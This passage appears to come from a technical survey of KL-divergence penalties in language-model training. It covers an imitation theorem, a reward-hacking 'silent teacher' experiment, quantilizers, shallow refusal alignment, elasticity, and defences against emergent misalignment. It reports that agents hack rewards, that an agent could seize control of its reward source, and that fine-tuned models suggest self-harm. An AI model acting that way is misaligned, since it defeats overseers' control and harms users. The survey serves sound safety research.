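### A theorem about new situations

More data might shrink the imitator's 1%, but the paper's main theorem shows why this barely helps in new situations, even for an ideal imitator. The ideal is Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run exactly. It gives every program that could generate the person's actions a prior weight of 2^(−length in bits), updates the weights as it observes the person, and predicts with the weighted average of all the programs.

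Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x. Let q be the imitator, U the utility function that training maximises, h the history so far and E an event that has just happened for the first time. Choose any level of expected utility v below the best achievable. Theorem 1 states that some policy p has an expected utility above v and also satisfies

KL(p ‖ q) < Δ · log 2, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v · q(h)) + d.

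The constant d covers a small amount of fixed code. The third term is the complexity of a single number, the target utility times the probability that the imitator assigned to the history, and a suitable choice of v can make that number simpler. (The paper prints the looser bound Δ / log 2, but its proof supports the version here.) This means that once something new and easily described happens, a policy can earn nearly the highest possible reward with limited KL divergence, however safely the trusted people behaved.

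The proof constructs programs that switch behaviour:

1. Take any program in the imitator's collection. Write a second program that behaves identically until E happens, then searches for a policy with utility above v and follows it.
2. The second program is at most Δ bits longer, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first.
3. Until E happens, both programs make the same predictions. Earlier data therefore can't favour either one, and the ratio of their weights stays the same.
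4. Do this for every program. Together, the switching programs hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight, and after E they all predict the high-reward policy.
5. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the high-reward policy gives it. The logarithm of the ratio, and hence the KL divergence, is at most Δ · log 2.

If Δ were 100 bits, the total KL divergence from the imitator would be at most 69 nats for everything the model did from then on. A policy can also copy the imitator until E happens, which adds no divergence and leaves the whole budget for later.

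The bound does not depend on the amount of training data. More data uses up some simple events, which raises K(E), but others always remain. The trillionth time step, for example, is a new event when it arrives, and "one trillion" has a much shorter description than most 13-digit numbers. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

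The failure that Kwa and colleagues described requires rare, enormous rewards. Here utility always lies between 0 and 1, so capping the reward does not rule out the problem. Cohen and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that near-maximal reward is harmful. They reason that a capable agent might get the most reward by seizing control of whatever sets its reward and stopping people from interfering. Their theorem shows only that a suitable policy exists, and training might not find it.

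### The teacher experiment

To look for a similar effect in a real model, Cohen and colleagues simulated chats between a teacher and a student. Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight base model, wrote the student's lines, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's. A classifier scored the mood of each student reply from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each chat ended at 256 tokens. Mixtral was also the reference model, predicting what the teacher would write.

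The team first tried an ordinary penalty with a fixed β. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer restrained it, and a β large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. So they built a hard limit into the agent's network. Each chat had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats, and the network set how much of the remaining budget to use on each token. They trained three agents with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others.

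With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to write nothing, and the student's replies became empty too. The classifier rated an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. A cheerful reply could earn up to 1, but empty turns are shorter, so more of them fit in a chat. If a normal exchange takes 40 tokens and an empty one takes 8, a 256-token chat has room for six normal exchanges, worth at most 6 in total, or 32 empty ones, worth 16. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for more turns. A budget of 10 nats was too little for the agent to change the spacing or reliably keep the student silent, but it still used almost all of that budget to move towards silence, with moderate success.

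Nearly all of the penalty came in the first few turns, because a language model tends to continue a recent pattern in its context. Suppose Mixtral gives the first empty turn a probability of 1 in 1,000, the second 1 in 10, the third 1 in 2 and every later one 99%. The first three turns add 6.9, 2.3 and 0.7 nats, about 10 in total, and each later turn adds only 0.01.

OpenAI's target for happy stories, 10 nats, corresponds to text that the reference model writes about once in 22,000 (e^10) attempts. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was more than 10 nats from the people behind the training data while staying within 10 nats of Mixtral, the kind of gap their theory predicts. But they did not measure how often such silences occur in the data.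 Mixtral learned from documents, and some of these, such as unfinished worksheets, may leave a blank after a speaker's name more often than real teachers stay silent.

Over 256 tokens, 20 nats average only 0.08 nats per token, far below the 5 nats per token in OpenAI's overtrained summaries. To test whether spreading the same total KL divergence over a longer chat would keep the agent closer to Mixtral, the team retrained the agents on chats of 512 tokens. The share of empty teacher replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, because more of the chat came after the switch. They conclude that developers should consider total KL divergence instead of the average per token. This may also explain their trouble with a fixed β, since the penalty applies to the switch once but the agent is rewarded for silence on every later turn.

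GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, then compared pairs of transcripts. It usually preferred the one with less optimisation behind it:

| Comparison | Less optimised transcript judged "better" | Less optimised transcript judged "more complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 10-nat agents | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Mixtral against the 20-nat agents | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agents against 20-nat agents | 82.3% | 85.7% |

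A silent teacher is condescending at worst. The team acknowledges that Mixtral and the training process were too weak to test the theorem directly. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can steer an imitator into a simple, unusual behaviour while keeping KL divergence low, but it does not test the theorem's link between simplicity and high reward. In the theorem, the high-reward policy is simple because "maximise U" is a short instruction, whereas silence is simple in itself and happened to score well under this reward. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism helps explain the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured at moderate divergences, but one task with six agents is weak evidence for such a general explanation.

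### An imitator that asks for help

They propose fixing this with a more cautious reference model. Suppose three models of the person are equally plausible, and they assign probabilities of 0%, 0% and 3% to the button. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages these to get 1%, while a pessimistic imitator takes the lowest, 0%.

The pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of its models assigns to it, so when the models disagree, the probabilities add up to less than 1. If three models give a left turn 90%, 70% and 60%, and a right turn 10%, 30% and 40%, the imitator turns left 60% of the time and right 10% of the time. In the remaining 30% of cases, it asks the person it is imitating to choose.

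To decide which models count as plausible, the method ranks them by their current weight. A model counts if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it, so a smaller α admits more models. As long as the true model of the person is among them, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. It follows that

KL(p ‖ pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(p ‖ person),

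so any limit on the first also limits the second. The chance that the true model ever drops out is at most α divided by its prior weight. Cohen and colleagues sum up the new principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

The design comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which illustrates it with a simulated travel agent. She picks restaurants for three clients by choosing four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. Each client wants each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which allows 531,441 possible models of her choices. A client who can tell that the recommendations don't fit will quit. Over 20 runs of 32,768 time steps each, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, roughly 4% of the clients' requests, and nobody quit.

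Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that the imitator's requests become rarer over time. They bound the expected sum, over all time steps, of the cube of the probability of asking. The bound is finite but very loose. For the travel agent, assuming equal prior weights, it is about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

The method has other drawbacks. Nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of it for a language model, so it remains untested as a reference for reward training. The guarantee requires the true model of the person to be among the candidates, and somebody must be available to answer questions. Staying close to what people might do also limits how far a system can surpass them. In an earlier paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Cohen and Hutter describe an agent that pursues reward pessimistically and consults a mentor, and they argue informally that it could outperform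 its mentor.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) offers a related method that computers can run. Given k models, it draws an answer from one of them at random. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models give it, divided by the average of all k probabilities. After a fixed number of rejections, it abstains. If two of three models give an answer zero probability, the method always rejects it at s = 1 or s = 2. The protection depends on having s safe models, and models trained on similar web text may share mistakes.

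Developers can also make the reward model itself pessimistic. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that training with an ordinary reward model worked much better with a KL penalty. After the reward model was trained further to be pessimistic, training worked better without the penalty. This supports the view that the penalty acts as a brake.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed another way to limit optimisation in her 2016 paper on quantilizers. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by expected utility and picks one at random from the top share q (the best 10% if q = 0.1), weighted by their original probabilities. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so the expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution,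 which is 10 times at q = 0.1 and 100 times at q = 0.01.

A quantilizer's KL divergence from the trusted distribution is at most log(1/q), or 2.3 nats at q = 0.1. A model held to the same KL limit can still make some actions far more likely than a quantilizer could, because the limit applies only to an average. If a disastrous action has a one-in-a-million probability under the trusted distribution, a 0.1-quantilizer takes it at most once in 100,000 times, while a model with a KL limit of 2.3 nats could take it about 20% of the time.

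*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the trusted actions have an acceptable average hidden harm and the stated goal never underestimates an action's true value by more than a fixed amount. Without that limit, the guarantee fails. Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple game environments where reinforcement learning exploited a flawed score. In one, it learned to make a hopping robot lean forward until it fell over. The quantilizers beat reinforcement learning on the true goal in all three. A 0.01-quantilizer also did substantially better than plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two environments, including a pinball game that was the only environment where the theoretical guarantee applied.

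Quantilizers have the same weakness as the KL penalty if the trusted distribution is an imitation. In the earlier example, the imitator pressed a button 1% of the time, although the person never pressed it. If the utility function ranked the button highest, a 0.01-quantilizer built on the imitator would press it every time, while one built on the person's real behaviour never would. The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* raises a similar concern about sampling many plans from a language model and keeping the best. The rarer the plan, the more likely the model is imitating something other than a good person, such as a deceptive AI. A commenter thought an unsafe training distribution was a more serious problem than the statistical trade-off between safety and selection.

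It also matters whether a quantilizer selects whole plans or single steps. If it picks a plan from the top 10%, no plan becomes more than 10 times as likely, but if it picks each of 100 steps from the top 10%, a particular sequence could become up to 10¹⁰⁰ times as likely. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

### Sentences or plans

A forum debate about the KL penalty involves a similar distinction. The question *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* begins with a story about a device that grants wishes by any available means. Asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building, it blows the building up. The questioner suggests that modern reinforcement learning makes such surprises less likely, because it raises the probability of actions that worked and changes the rest as little as possible. They concede that developers want the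 smallest change in outcomes, which is different from the smallest change in actions. A reply builds on this concession by arguing that the penalty mostly governs sentences and hardly restrains long-term plans.

The silent teacher example partly supports that reply. A KL divergence over whole transcripts covers plans, but most of the agent's penalty came from its first few silences, much as most of the penalty for a fluent answer with one bad turn comes from that turn.

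On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* objected that this kind of safety works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another thought rewards generalise further than behaviour. A person could sensibly reward a cure for malaria even if no person would have taken some of the steps towards it. A strict penalty on unusual steps would block that work too.

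A third commenter compared the result to adversarial images, which fool a classifier with changes too small for people to notice. They proposed applying the penalty at several scales, for example to the tokens and also to a summary of the transcript. The teacher's silence adds little to the penalty token by token, but "the teacher ignored the student throughout" would be an odd summary of a lesson. The commenter noted that someone would have to test whether odd behaviour produces improbable summaries.

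Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, studied a more formal version of penalising outcomes. Their penalty compares how often two policies reach each situation and act in each way there, a quantity known as the occupancy measure. A car that swerves off a bridge differs from a careful driver in a single action, but every later situation is different. They also replaced KL with the χ² divergence,

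the average, over answers y from p, of p(y)/q(y), minus 1.

The χ² divergence uses the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm, so it penalises large increases much more than KL divergence does. Raising the probability of a disaster from one in a million to 20% gives a KL divergence of 2.3 nats but a χ² divergence of about 40,000.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that with enough of this penalty, improving the flawed reward guarantees some improvement in the true one, provided the two are correlated under the reference policy. In simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood-sugar control, and in RLHF, penalising the occupancy measure led to higher true reward than penalising actions. The choice of penalty matters more for agents that operate machines or software than for an ordinary chatbot, because a chatbot's situation is just the text so far, which a penalty on whole transcripts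 already covers.

A later test was less encouraging. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compared a safe policy, one that exploited the flawed reward, and one trained on the true reward in small grid worlds, to see whether any penalty weight would rank the third policy highest. With a KL penalty on occupancy and one of the two agent types tested, such a weight existed in all ten runs of one grid world and in none of the runs of the other three. In many cases, a penalty strong enough to rule out the exploit also ruled out the improvement, because both required visiting places the safe policy seldom went.

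## Refusals that change only the first words

The silent teacher had to depart from Mixtral only in its first few turns, because Mixtral then continued the pattern on its own. Safety training appears to use a similar shortcut. Base models often comply with harmful requests, so developers have to shift them away from their pretrained likelihoods, and most of that shift is in the first few words of an answer.

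### Measuring the change token by token

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the base models Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the aligned chat models that Meta and Google built from them. They used 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 judge the answers. The aligned models' refusals used set phrases, with Llama beginning "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time and Gemma beginning "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

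The team then supplied the base models with the first words of a refusal and let them write the rest.

| Opening supplied | Harmful answers, Llama base | Harmful answers, Gemma base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without any added words, the aligned models gave harmful answers 0% (Llama) and 2.1% (Gemma) of the time, so a few opening words made the base models look nearly as safe. People who begin by declining a request seldom go on to fulfil it, and the base models had learned this pattern from ordinary text. Safety training can therefore change only the first words of a refusal and leave most of it to the pretrained model's likelihood.

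To find where training had changed the models, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers written by another model and computed the KL divergence from the aligned model to the base model at each token, given the text so far. The divergence was far higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found a similar decline for Llama 3.1 8B, from about 1.8 nats at the start to about 0.5 later. Even 0.5 nats per token adds up to 100 nats over 200 tokens, so the later text also changes. But the tokens the base model favoured more than the aligned model did were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words, which suggests that much of the later difference is style.

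The KL penalty averages over the trained model's own answers, which are nearly all refusals when the request is harmful. These figures are instead measured on harmful text, so they show how the aligned model would continue if it had already begun to comply. It would continue much as the base model does. Such safety is easily undone, and even further training on harmless tasks can weaken it.

### Whether the penalty is to blame

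The KL penalty adds up over the tokens of an answer, so we might expect a penalised model to become safe by changing as few tokens as possible.

The smallest change that would make every answer harmless is small. Llama's base model gave harmless answers 31.4% of the time. If that rate held for every prompt, a model that gave only those answers, in the same proportions, would diverge from the base model by log(1/0.314), or about 1.2 nats. For Gemma, the divergence would be 1.9 nats. Most of this divergence would fall on the opening words, because they largely determine whether an answer is harmful.

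Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, formalises this as a theorem. At each point in an answer, let h be the expected harm of the finished text, given the tokens so far. A token matters to safety training only if the choice of token changes h. If the first k tokens settle whether the answer is harmful, h is constant after them, so the gradient of expected harm at later positions is zero. The KL penalty then keeps the token probabilities at those positions equal to the base model's. More generally, when the weight on harm is small, the divergence from the base model at each position grows at most in proportion to the variance in h that the position accounts for. Young concludes that shallow safety is the best solution to the standard objective and that better optimisation or more data would not remove it.

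The gradient would still be zero at β = 0, however, so the penalty is not the cause. The penalty also allows deeper safety where an answer can still turn back to a refusal. Suppose an answer has begun badly, the base model would turn back 1% of the time, and turning back earns 10β more reward. The formula for the optimum then gives a 99.6% chance of turning back. The trained model then differs from the base model by about 4.6 nats at that point, but if it begins badly only once in 10,000 answers, this difference adds less than 0.0005 nats to the penalty.

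In practice, training does not reach this optimum, and Qi and colleagues give a simple reason. A model that nearly always refuses immediately rarely writes a harmful opening during reinforcement learning, so it isn't rewarded for learning to recover from one. Supervised examples don't teach recovery either, because nobody naturally writes an answer that starts to comply and then refuses.

### Autoregressive consistency

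Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, derive shallow safety for supervised fine-tuning, even though it has no KL term. They start from what they call autoregressive consistency, a language model's tendency to continue an answer the way it began. In the idealised version, once an answer passes some length, the base model gives each actual next token a probability above 1 − ε, where ε can be arbitrarily small.

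Supervised training on an example refusal reduces the loss −log p for each token, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The model computes p from a score for each possible token, and the derivative of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is p − 1. This derivative has a size of 0.95 for an opening word that the base model gives a probability of 5%, but only 0.01 for a later word with a probability of 99%. Most of the gradient therefore comes from the opening words.

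Lyu and colleagues prove that each late token contributes at most a constant times roughly √(2ε) to the gradient. The same bound applies to DPO, whose gradient is a weighted difference between the gradients for the preferred answer and the rejected one. One training step barely changes the late tokens, so they remain predictable and the next step barely changes them either. The proof covers only a limited total amount of training, because the learning rate it allows shrinks as the number of steps grows.

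To test the assumption on real models, the team measured next-token probabilities for 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. For two Llama base models, the probability rose sharply after the first few tokens but then levelled off at around 0.5. They present this as a softer version of the assumption. At ε = 0.5, though, every probability distribution satisfies the bound on how strongly a token's probabilities respond to its scores, so the theorem no longer implies anything special about late tokens. The simple calculation still gives a smaller derivative later in the answer, 0.5 instead of 0.95, but the difference is a factor of about two rather than a hundred.

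### Telling the causes apart

The most useful evidence comes from a comparison without a KL penalty. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with a supervised loss on either ordinary refusals or recovery examples, which contain the start of a harmful answer followed by a refusal. They then tested whether the models could recover from a harmful opening. Models trained on ordinary refusals gave harmful answers in 75% to 84% of cases, depending on the length of the opening, compared with 4% to 21% for models trained on recovery examples.

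Safety can stay shallow even when training includes no penalty, and training on examples with bad openings deepens it using the same kind of loss. But the starting model had already gone through RLHF, so this experiment does not show that supervised training alone would have made a base model's safety shallow. A cleaner test would be to train copies of one base model with supervised learning and with reinforcement learning at several values of β, including zero, and compare the changes token by token.

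Bach and colleagues propose that position itself is another cause, because late tokens depend on longer chains of earlier text and so receive weaker gradients. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) provides some evidence against this as the main cause. In its method, the model writes an assessment of the request before it commits to a decision. The divergence between the aligned and unaligned models was spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. If position alone mattered, the divergence should have peaked at the first word. The pattern fits Young's account, in which training changes the tokens that determine the outcome. It also fits autoregressive consistency, because the text becomes easier to predict once the model has written its decision.

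Researchers could distinguish those two accounts by using long refusals whose later sentences are varied and unpredictable. Supervised training on these refusals should change the late tokens, whereas reinforcement learning that rewards only harmlessness should leave the late tokens close to the base model. Measuring KL divergence alone would not be enough. Young points out that all positions share the same weights, so training the opening can change later text without making the model better at recovering. The proposed test is to measure both the KL divergence and the probability of returning to a refusal at each position.

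The evidence so far suggests that a missing training signal is the main cause. The penalty helps keep the model close to the base model where that signal is missing, but removing the penalty would not teach the model to recover.

### Elasticity

Even when training does change a model, later training may bring the old behaviour back. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this tendency elasticity and explain it through data compression. A program that predicts text well can also compress it, because more probable tokens need fewer bits (3 for a probability of 1/8, about 10 for 1/1,000). Training a model on several datasets is like designing one code for all of them, and a good code is fitted mainly to the largest.

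Their theorem concerns a model trained on a large pretraining set and a much smaller alignment set, to which someone adds a still smaller third set. As the third set grows, the model's compression of the alignment set changes faster than its compression of the pretraining set, by a factor on the order of the ratio of their sizes. If the pretraining set is 100,000 times as large, the fit to the alignment data changes about 100,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches the weak spring more, and in their analogy

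size of dataset × change in KL divergence from the model to that dataset

is the same for both datasets.

The theorem treats all the data as if the model had learned it together, but developers train in stages, with the alignment data near the end. If size alone determined influence, a comparatively tiny alignment set would hardly have changed the model. The experiments are therefore more important than the spring analogy.

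To test "resistance", the team fine-tuned three Llama base models on three datasets, saved each model at three points, and collected answers from every saved version. They then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers, and later versions on earlier versions' answers. Training later versions on earlier answers gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons. For Llama-2-7B on general instructions, training the last version on the first version's answers gave a loss of 0.167, compared with 0.235 in the other direction. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The comparison is also weakened by using different target texts in the two directions, because the earlier version's answers may simply be easier to predict.

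To study "rebound", researchers trained Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour, either positive film reviews or safe dialogue, and then on smaller amounts of the opposite. Models trained on more of the desired examples scored better at first, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower. The decline then slowed, which the researchers attribute to the models being close to their pretrained behaviour.

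Rebound also grew with scale. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones fell faster at first and then more slowly. TinyLlama showed the same pattern as its pretraining increased from 2.0 to 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens. These ranges are narrow, and a larger model may fall faster because it learns anything faster, including the opposite behaviour. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their theory depends on an assumed distribution of the data, that they did not follow elasticity through the whole of pretraining and alignment, and that they have yet to quantify how elasticity relates to scale.

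Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured the direction of the change more directly in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They fine-tuned aligned models on harmless instructions, choosing examples by gradient size. Training Qwen 2.5 7B on examples with large gradients left it closer to its pretrained version (a KL divergence of 0.14) than to its aligned version (0.25). Examples with moderate gradients left it about equally far from both (0.18 and 0.17). Llama 3.1 8B moved in the same direction but stayed much closer to its aligned version throughout.

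This is consistent with elasticity, but the large-gradient examples were mostly tasks with short answers, which clash with an aligned model's wordy style. Part of the return to the pretrained model may therefore be a change in format rather than values. An example's gradient also correlated only modestly with the direction back to the pretrained weights, at 0.18 to 0.41 in parts of the last layer, and did not correlate with it in the middle layers.

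None of these experiments needed a KL penalty towards the base model. If elasticity is real, dropping the penalty does not remove the influence of pretraining. Developers who want lasting changes would then have to train for them or start from better pretraining data.

### Training the rest of the answer

Recovery examples are the simplest way to do that. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 of them. Half the time, the refusal came after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, and otherwise it came immediately. They mixed in ordinary instructions with the model's original answers, which works like a forward KL penalty towards that model on ordinary prompts. After fine-tuning, the model diverged more from the base model at later tokens of harmful text, and it continued harmful answers 3–5% of the time, down from 42–57%. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model on general instructions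 fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

The base model can even serve as something to move away from. In their 2025 paper, Bach and colleagues train a model to imitate a teacher whose token scores are

1.2 × aligned model's scores − 0.2 × base model's scores,

which exaggerates every difference between the two. An extra penalty on harmful text suppresses the 100 tokens that the base model favours most strongly over the aligned one. After a harmful opening, the rate of harmful answers fell from 90.1% to 14.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Across four models and five tests of general ability, the largest loss was 1.2 points.

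Training a model to recover from a bad opening does not protect the whole answer. A 2026 method by Lyu and colleagues trains on lapses throughout a refusal. For each example, it considers 32 places, picks the one from which the current model is least likely to recover, and trains the model to refuse from there. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, failure rates after a lapse in the middle of an answer fell to 3–6%, compared with 18–34% for a model trained on recovery examples that covered only the opening. On Gemma 2 9B, however, failure rates after a bad opening were higher with the new method, at 14–29% compared with 7–23% for training on the opening-only examples.

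Deeper changes may also weaken some of a model's other abilities. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue for the opposite approach in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*. The "safety tax" is the loss of reasoning ability that safety training causes. In their method, a frozen copy of the model is given an instruction that makes it safer. The model in training doesn't see this instruction, but learns to match the copy's token probabilities on answers that the model in training has written. On ordinary prompts, the copy is told to be helpful, and a separate KL term keeps the trained model close to the copy.

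Fu and colleagues compared a copy instructed in this way with the original model on 500 harmful prompts. The divergence peaked in the first 10 tokens and declined after about 30. Their method concentrates training on these early tokens. Compared with training on fixed safe answers, it improved the trade-off between safety and reasoning by 8.85 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5.49 points for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, with smaller gains for larger models. Safety also improved under adversarial testing. A shallow change may therefore be enough for many purposes if training targets the right tokens, but these results don't establish how well a model recovers late in an answer.

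Reasoning models need protection beyond the opening, because they can write harmful details in their chain of thought and still refuse at the end. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, therefore reward safety in the reasoning as well as in the answer. To protect ordinary reasoning, they compare the gradient for safety, s, with the gradient for reasoning tasks, g. If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product s · g is negative, they replace s with

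s − ( s · g / |g|² ) · g.

This removes the part of the safety update that would reduce reasoning performance. For example, if s is (3, −1) and g is (0, 1), the corrected update is (3, 0). The guarantee is exact only for very small training steps, but Sun and colleagues report better safety without losing general reasoning in models from 1.5 to 671 billion parameters. If the conflict were severe, the correction would also remove much of the safety update, so they train on the reasoning examples that conflict with it least.

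## Fine-tuning held close to an aligned model

Once a model is aligned, developers can preserve its safety training during later training by using it as the reference and penalizing divergence from it. A penalty for diverging from the base model doesn't protect safety training. An aligned reference is useful because many companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples, and such training can undo far more than the customer meant to change.

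### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned aligned models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, to answer programming requests with code that contained security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting self-harm in reply to an everyday question. This spread from a narrow set of bad examples to broad bad conduct is called emergent misalignment. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), neither secure code nor insecure code presented as educational had this effect.

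Researchers disagree about how robust this misalignment is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping training early usually avoided it while keeping over 90% of task performance. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that it depends heavily on minor features of the training data. A difference in response length largely explained why a few good examples had seemed to cure it. The rates below are therefore specific to particular models and datasets.

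### Five defences compared

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested what a company could do during a customer's fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four harmful datasets, one of insecure code and three of subtly bad answers about law, medicine and security. Each supplied 5,400 training examples. With the KL penalty, training minimised

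−log p(example answer) + λ · KL(p ‖ q),

where q is the original instruction-tuned model and λ, which plays the role of β, was 0.1. The team measured the divergence on the fine-tuning examples, not on the model's own answers.

The second defence, LDIFS, penalises changes in the model's internal activations instead of its output probabilities. Preventive steering adds an "evil" direction to those activations only during training, which reduces the pressure on the weights to shift that way. Inoculation prompting does something similar with a training prompt that describes the model as an evil, malicious assistant. The last defence, interleaving, mixes an extra 5% of ordinary helpful answers into the customer's data. The team picked these answers either at random or by a method described below.

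A language model then judged the answers to 24 general questions and to held-out questions from the domain of the training data. These are averages over the four datasets, with one run for each:

| Defence | Misaligned answers, general questions | Misaligned answers, trained domain | Incoherent answers, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
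| LDIFS | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| Interleaving, random | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| Interleaving, selected | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

The KL penalty cut broad misalignment by 91–92% on every dataset and kept the answers coherent. It also blocked much of what the examples taught. The rate of bad answers within the domain fell from 51.7% to 35.8% for medicine and from 22.7% to 8.7% for law. A company might want to stop customers from teaching a model to give bad legal advice, but the bad advice in this experiment stands in for any narrow behaviour that an aligned model wouldn't normally show, and the penalty applies to useful behaviours of this kind as well as harmful ones.

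To test how the KL penalty affects harmless tasks, the team invented algebra problems in which the operators swap meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the three swapped versions from 0–1% to 30–38%, but with the penalty it stayed at 0–1%. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, accuracy rose from zero to 44.6% with the penalty and to 41.6% without it.

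The difference may come from how strongly the original model expects a different answer. The Faroese answers are phrases from a passage in the model's context, so it probably already gives them a reasonable probability, whereas the ordinary algebra in its training data makes the swapped answers very unlikely. If the original model gives a required token a probability of one in a thousand, the loss at λ = 0.1 is lowest when the trained model gives it 97%. If the original model gives it one in a million, the loss is lowest at only 69%, and an answer that needs five such tokens would be right about 15% of the time. The measured scores were even lower, so the minimum of the loss doesn't fully explain them.

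The team also trained a 3-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on school mathematics. Accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a penalty, to 88% at β = 0.1 and to 78% at β = 0.3, but fell to 61% at β = 1. With preventive steering it ended at 66% or 38%, depending on the steering strength. Interleaving did not hurt accuracy.

### Choosing data by a likelihood ratio

The selected form of interleaving gave the best overall results. To choose the examples, Kaczér and colleagues first made several misaligned models on purpose, none of them trained on the dataset they were defending against. They then scored each candidate answer by

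(misaligned models' loss − aligned model's loss) / (aligned model's loss + ε),

where the loss is the average negative log-probability per token and ε is a small constant that keeps very short answers from dominating. The score therefore measures a gap in perplexity. An answer that costs the aligned model 0.5 nats per token and the misaligned models 1.5 scores about 2. One that costs both 1.5 scores zero.

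The numerator is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, the same kind of quantity that Christian and colleagues used to compare Llama with Gemma. Here it only selects the data. Training then uses the ordinary loss, with no penalty for distance from a reference model. A broadly misaligned model predicts the chosen answers badly, so drifting towards broad misalignment raises the loss on them. Learning swapped operators, or even bad legal advice, hardly affects that loss. The KL penalty, by contrast, discourages every change to the model's outputs on the customer's examples, including the change the customer wants.

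Many of the highest-scoring answers were refusals, because misaligned models often comply with requests that aligned ones refuse. Training on these refusals made answers to general questions less coherent, so the team removed answers with words such as "sorry" or "cannot" near the beginning.

On a 32-billion-parameter model, the selection mattered less. Broad misalignment averaged 30.3% with no defence, 5.2% with random examples, 4.5% with selected ones and 2.8% with the KL penalty. Selected data clearly outperformed random data only when the team added 50% instead of 5%. The advantage of selected data over the penalty at this size was that the model still learned the narrow task, giving misaligned answers in the trained domain 40.7% of the time, compared with 18.7% under the penalty and 44.4% with no defence.

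### Why broad misalignment is easier to learn

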